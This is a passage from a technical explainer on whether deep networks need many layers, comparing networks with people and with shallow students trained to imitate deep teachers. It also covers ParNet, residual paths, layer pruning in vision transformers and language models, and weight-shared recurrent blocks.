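Besides comparing layers, Kheradpisheh and colleagues compared whole networks with people. They used the rendered objects described earlier, at seven levels of variation. Six of their eight networks had eight layers, OverFeat had nine, and a VGG network had 19. The 26 people saw each image for 25 milliseconds. A noise pattern followed 25 milliseconds later, to limit feedback from later to earlier brain areas. For the networks, the researchers fitted linear classifiers to 1,500 images and tested them on 750 others.

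| Variation, natural backgrounds | Result |
|---|---|
| Level 1 (almost none) | A linear classifier on the pixels did better than most of the networks |
| Level 4 (intermediate) | In the eight-layer networks, only the last three layers matched people |
| Level 7 (widest) | Two eight-layer networks matched people, the 19-layer network beat them, and the pixel classifier was at chance |

One would expect this pattern if depth helps more under greater variation, but the networks also differed in other ways. The VGG network uses 3×3 filters throughout, whereas the first layer of AlexNet uses 11×11 filters and moves them four pixels at a time.

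Such differences mattered even between networks of equal depth. CNN-S and AlexNet both have eight layers, but only CNN-S matched people at the widest variation. CNN-S has smaller filters in its first layer, moves them in smaller steps and has more channels in its later layers. OverFeat has nine layers but did worse on plain backgrounds than the shallow model HMAX. The researchers suspect that OverFeat's 230,400 features led the classifier to overfit. The training photographs probably mattered less, because AlexNet and a network of nearly the same design trained on a different collection scored about the same.

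In *Humans and deep networks largely agree on which kinds of variation* (2016), Kheradpisheh and colleagues compared AlexNet with the 19-layer VGG network while controlling size, position and the two kinds of rotation separately. At the widest setting, size and position changed by up to 60%, and objects turned by up to 90° in either direction.

When only one of the four properties varied, both networks were about 100% accurate at every level. When three varied together, both became less accurate at the wider levels, and the 19-layer network did only slightly better than AlexNet, which has eleven fewer layers. The task therefore got harder with more nuisance variables, as Patel and colleagues assumed in 2015. As in the first study, nobody trained a shallower network on the rendered objects.

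### Shallow networks that imitate deep ones

A shallow network may do badly because it can't represent a good solution, or because training doesn't find one. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, tried to tell these apart by training shallow networks to imitate deep ones. They first trained a deep "teacher". They then ran it on many examples and trained a shallow "student" to reproduce the teacher's scores for every category, by minimising

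Σ ‖student's scores − teacher's scores‖²

The scores give the student more information than the correct label does. For a photograph of a cat, the teacher might score "dog" far higher than "truck". If the student succeeds, a shallow network can evidently represent a solution about as good as the teacher's.

The table gives results for recognising speech sounds and CIFAR-10 images. In most cases the teacher was an ensemble of deep networks whose scores the researchers averaged.

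| Task | Hidden layers | Training | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 1 | Labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| Speech | 1 | Imitation | 12 million | 21.6% |
| Speech | 3 | Labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| Speech | 4, one convolutional | Labels | 13 million | 19.5% |
| Speech | 1 | Imitation | 180 million | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2, one convolutional | Labels | 70 million | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2, one convolutional | Imitation | 70 million | 14.2% |
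| CIFAR-10 | 4, three convolutional | Labels | 2.1 million | 12.0% |

The speech result is more convincing. With the same number of parameters and the same recordings, a network with one hidden layer trained by imitation performed as well as an ordinary network with three. The shallow network could therefore represent the better solution, but training on labels had not produced it. However, the shallow network needed about 14 times as many parameters to come close to the convolutional network.

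On CIFAR-10 the student had about 33 times as many parameters as the best single deep network and still made more errors. It also had an advantage over the shallow network trained on labels, because Ba and Caruana added a million unlabelled photographs for the imitation. (Their paper lists only about 35,000 parameters for the deep network. That can't be right, since its fully connected layer of 1,000 units reads 128 channels and so needs at least 128,000 weights. The 2.1 million in the table comes from the follow-up study.)

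That follow-up, *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (Urban, Geras and colleagues, 2016), tested imitation on CIFAR-10 more thoroughly. The teacher was an ensemble of 16 networks, each with ten hidden layers, and had an accuracy of 93.8%. For every combination of depth and size, an automatic search chose the student's layer widths and training settings, which makes it less likely that a shallow student failed because it was poorly trained.

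| Student | 1 million parameters | 10 million | 31.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, no convolution | 65.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 2 hidden layers, no convolution | 66.2% | 73.4% | 74.3% |
| 5 hidden layers, no convolution | 66.4% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| 1 convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 3 convolutional layers | 90.7% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
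| 4 convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Each convolutional student also had one fully connected hidden layer. Depth mattered more than size among these students. A student with two convolutional layers and 1 million parameters did slightly better than a student with one convolutional layer and 31.6 million parameters. Extra layers helped little in students without convolution, and those with four or five hidden layers did worse than those with two or three, except at the smallest size.

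A minimum depth holds only for a given accuracy, parameter budget and training method. In the same table, a student with one million parameters needed three convolutional layers to reach 90%, but one with ten million needed only two. To reach 92%, a student needed four layers with ten million parameters and three with 31.6 million. Extra width can therefore lower the minimum. A better training method could also lower it, because these figures apply only to the students that Urban and colleagues managed to train.

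Urban and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks do need to be deep, but the students they trained to imitate deeper teachers didn't need to be as deep as those teachers. The student with four convolutional layers and ten million parameters came within 0.2 points of the accuracy of the best single teacher, which had twice as many hidden layers. Imitation helped the shallowest networks most, raising accuracy at ten million parameters by 2.7 points with one convolutional layer and by about 0.8 with four, so some of the advantage of depth comes from easier training.

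At the time of these results, 93% was a very good score on CIFAR-10. Large vision transformers now reach 99%, so a student that matched the 2016 teachers would score well below today's deep networks.

### A competitive network with twelve layers

Another way to reduce depth is to put layers side by side. Goyal, Bochkovskiy and colleagues (*Non-deep Networks*, 2021) built ParNet, which splits into three parallel streams that process the image at different resolutions and join near the end. Its longest path from input to output has 12 layers. They trained residual networks with the same procedure for comparison, and measured how often each network's first choice was correct on ImageNet.

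| Network | Depth | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParNet-S | 12 | 19 million | 75.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | 22 million | 74.1% |
| ParNet-M | 12 | 36 million | 76.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 26 million | 77.5% |
| ParNet-L | 12 | 55 million | 77.7% |
| ParNet-XL | 12 | 85 million | 78.6% |

ParNet-L matches ResNet-50 with about a quarter of the depth, but it has twice the parameters and does more than three times as much arithmetic. ResNet-50 also beats ParNet-M with fewer parameters. In this comparison, therefore, depth still helps for a given number of parameters and amount of arithmetic, although ParNet-S does better than the deeper ResNet-34. A 101-layer residual network did better than all of them, with 79.6% accuracy.

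Goyal and colleagues emphasise that a 12-layer network can exceed 80% accuracy. Their network, ParNet-XL, reached 80.7% after longer training, on larger images, with predictions averaged over ten crops of each image. The residual networks in the comparison were trained and tested without these additions.

The parallel streams account for little of the result, since a 12-layer version with a single stream and the same number of parameters scored 75.8%, against 76.6% for ParNet-M. A widened 12-layer residual network scored 73.5%, despite having slightly more parameters. The design of each layer therefore mattered more than the number of streams, and testing only a poorly designed shallow network would have made depth seem more necessary than it is.

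On CIFAR-10, a 12-layer ParNet with 15.5 million parameters had an error rate of 3.9%, compared with 4.6% for a residual network with 1,001 layers and 10.2 million parameters. Hundreds of layers are therefore unnecessary on this dataset. But ParNet is deeper than the five-layer network of Patel and colleagues, so it is not evidence that recognition works with fewer than five layers.

### What else changes when a network gets deeper

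Adding a convolutional layer also widens the receptive field, the part of the image that can affect a unit. Without pooling, the receptive field after L layers of 3×3 filters is 2L + 1 pixels wide, which is only 11 pixels after five layers. Pooling makes it widen faster. The student networks of Urban and colleagues had 5×5 filters with pooling between layers. In those with three convolutional layers, the receptive field was 5 pixels wide in the first layer, 14 in the second, and 32 in the third, the full width of a CIFAR-10 image. Accuracy levelled off at about the same depth, so the extra layers may have helped partly by widening the receptive field.

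A network can get a view of the whole image without more depth. Goyal and colleagues gave each of ParNet's convolutions a parallel branch that summarises the image and uses the summary to adjust the channels. This raised accuracy from 75.1% to 76.6% without lengthening the network's longest path.

Depth also affects the number of parameters. A layer of 3×3 filters with C input and C output channels has 9C² weights, so L such layers have 9LC². Doubling the depth without changing the number of weights requires dividing the width C by √2. An experiment that changes the depth must therefore also change the width or the number of parameters.

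Then there is the difficulty of training. To adjust the early layers, training passes an error signal backwards through all the later ones, and the signal can shrink at every step. Residual connections give it a way around each block. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, wrote out what this means for depth. With two blocks f₁ and f₂ and input x, the output is

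x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

With two blocks, information can pass through both, through either one, or around both, which makes four paths. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ paths, most of them about n/2 blocks long. In a 110-layer network with 54 blocks, more than 95% of the paths went through 19 to 35 blocks. But the error signal shrank so fast on long paths that almost all of it came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which made up 0.45% of all paths.

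Veit and colleagues then retrained the network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, which made the typical path about as short as the effective ones. Its error rate was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the ordinary version, a difference that was not statistically significant. Long paths are therefore unnecessary for training this network. The result doesn't show that a network with only 23 blocks would have been enough, because the random choice meant that all 54 blocks were trained.

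The comparison with an ensemble is also only approximate. The members of a true ensemble compute their outputs independently, but f₂ takes the output of f₁ as input, so the paths share computations.

### Removing and reordering layers

Veit and colleagues also deleted parts of trained networks. Removing any single layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Removing a single block from the 110-layer residual network usually made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that shrink the feature maps. With ten blocks removed, the error was around 20%. When they swapped pairs of blocks, the error rose gradually with the amount of reordering.

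The collapse of the VGG network doesn't show that it needed 15 layers. Deleting a layer gives the next one inputs unlike those it was trained on, and the tunnel experiments showed that a shorter VGG network trained from scratch can do as well as a longer one. Deletion does show that the remaining layers are enough when the network still performs well.

Vision transformers also have residual connections, but some can lose many more blocks than others. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, Viespoli and Nanni (2026) ranked the blocks of several models by how similar each block's output was to its input. They removed the blocks that changed the activations least and tested the models on ImageNet without retraining.

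| Model | Blocks | Accuracy when complete | Removed | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 40 | 86.5% | 10 blocks | 85.1% |
| SwinV2 | 24 | 84.7% | 16 half-blocks | 71.7% |
| ViT-Base | 12 | 80.3% | 1 block | about 73% |
| ViT-Base | 12 | 80.3% | 4 blocks | 3.3% |

In DINOv2, removing ten whole blocks did less harm than removing just the attention step or just the small feedforward network from ten blocks, perhaps because the two parts of a block depend on each other.

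DeiT-Base has the same 12-block architecture as ViT-Base but tolerated the removal of roughly twice as many blocks, so the number of blocks alone does not explain ViT-Base's fragility. The two models were also trained differently, with DeiT-Base learning from fewer images and with stronger data augmentation. The number of layers that can be removed from a network therefore does not measure the depth that ImageNet requires.

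Some of the damage came from the mismatch between the shortened network and its old output layer. Viespoli and Nanni fitted new linear classifiers for 12 other datasets and left everything else frozen. With 40 of its 80 half-blocks removed, DINOv2 kept a median of 98% of its accuracy. ViT-Base also stayed accurate after removals that had ruined its accuracy with the old output layer. DINOv3 was the exception, with a median accuracy below the complete model's however few parts they removed. They suggest that the 24-block DINOv3 may have little spare capacity because it was trained to imitate a teacher model with about seven billion parameters, but they tested only one model trained this way.

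The results also depend on how one chooses which layers to remove. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared several methods in language models. In Qwen3-8B, removing the layer chosen by the similarity of its activations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 9.6%. Removing the layer chosen by a different test, which swaps the positions of two layers and measures how much the predictions change, raised perplexity by only 2.5%. Viespoli and Nanni relied on the similarity of activations, so removing other blocks from ViT-Base might have done less harm.

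In language models too, depth can improve a network without making new kinds of computation possible. Csordás, Manning and Potts (*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, 2025) skipped single layers in Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on what the following layers computed, though it did affect next-word prediction. They also compared a shallow and a deep Qwen model by predicting the activations of one from those of the other. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers, as the slow version of the five-pixel network did.

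Yet Csordás and colleagues found that, among 132 language models, deeper ones tended to perform better even after controlling for other aspects of size. So a benefit from more layers is not evidence that the task contains more stages.

### Layers and processing steps

A recurrent network runs the same layers several times, so it can take more processing steps than it has layers. Thorat and colleagues' network, for example, had three layers but processed each image in four passes. A recurrent network unrolled over time is equivalent to a deeper network whose layers share weights.

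The ten layers that produce Telgarsky's sawtooth wave in the earlier example are identical, so a recurrent network can produce the same wave by running one layer ten times. The proofs that some functions need depth therefore set a minimum number of successive steps, not of separately trained layers.

*Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that the layers of vision transformers fall into a few consecutive groups with similar activations. The researchers replaced each group with a single block that runs repeatedly. Two such blocks recovered 96% of DINOv2's linear probe accuracy on ImageNet, and three recovered 98%. Most of DINOv2's blocks therefore don't need their own weights to reach nearly the same accuracy.

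*One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) notes that these networks still do worse than the originals, and that it remains open whether a single block could replace the whole stack. The networks are also trained to match the originals' activations at intermediate points, so they follow roughly the same sequence of steps. Their success therefore doesn't show that fewer steps would be enough.

The distinction also complicates the comparison with people. Kheradpisheh and colleagues showed a noise pattern after each image to restrict the brain to a single forward pass, but they acknowledge that it may not have blocked all feedback. If some feedback remained, people may have used more steps than their visual pathway has stages, and we can't infer the number of steps from the depth of a network that matches people.
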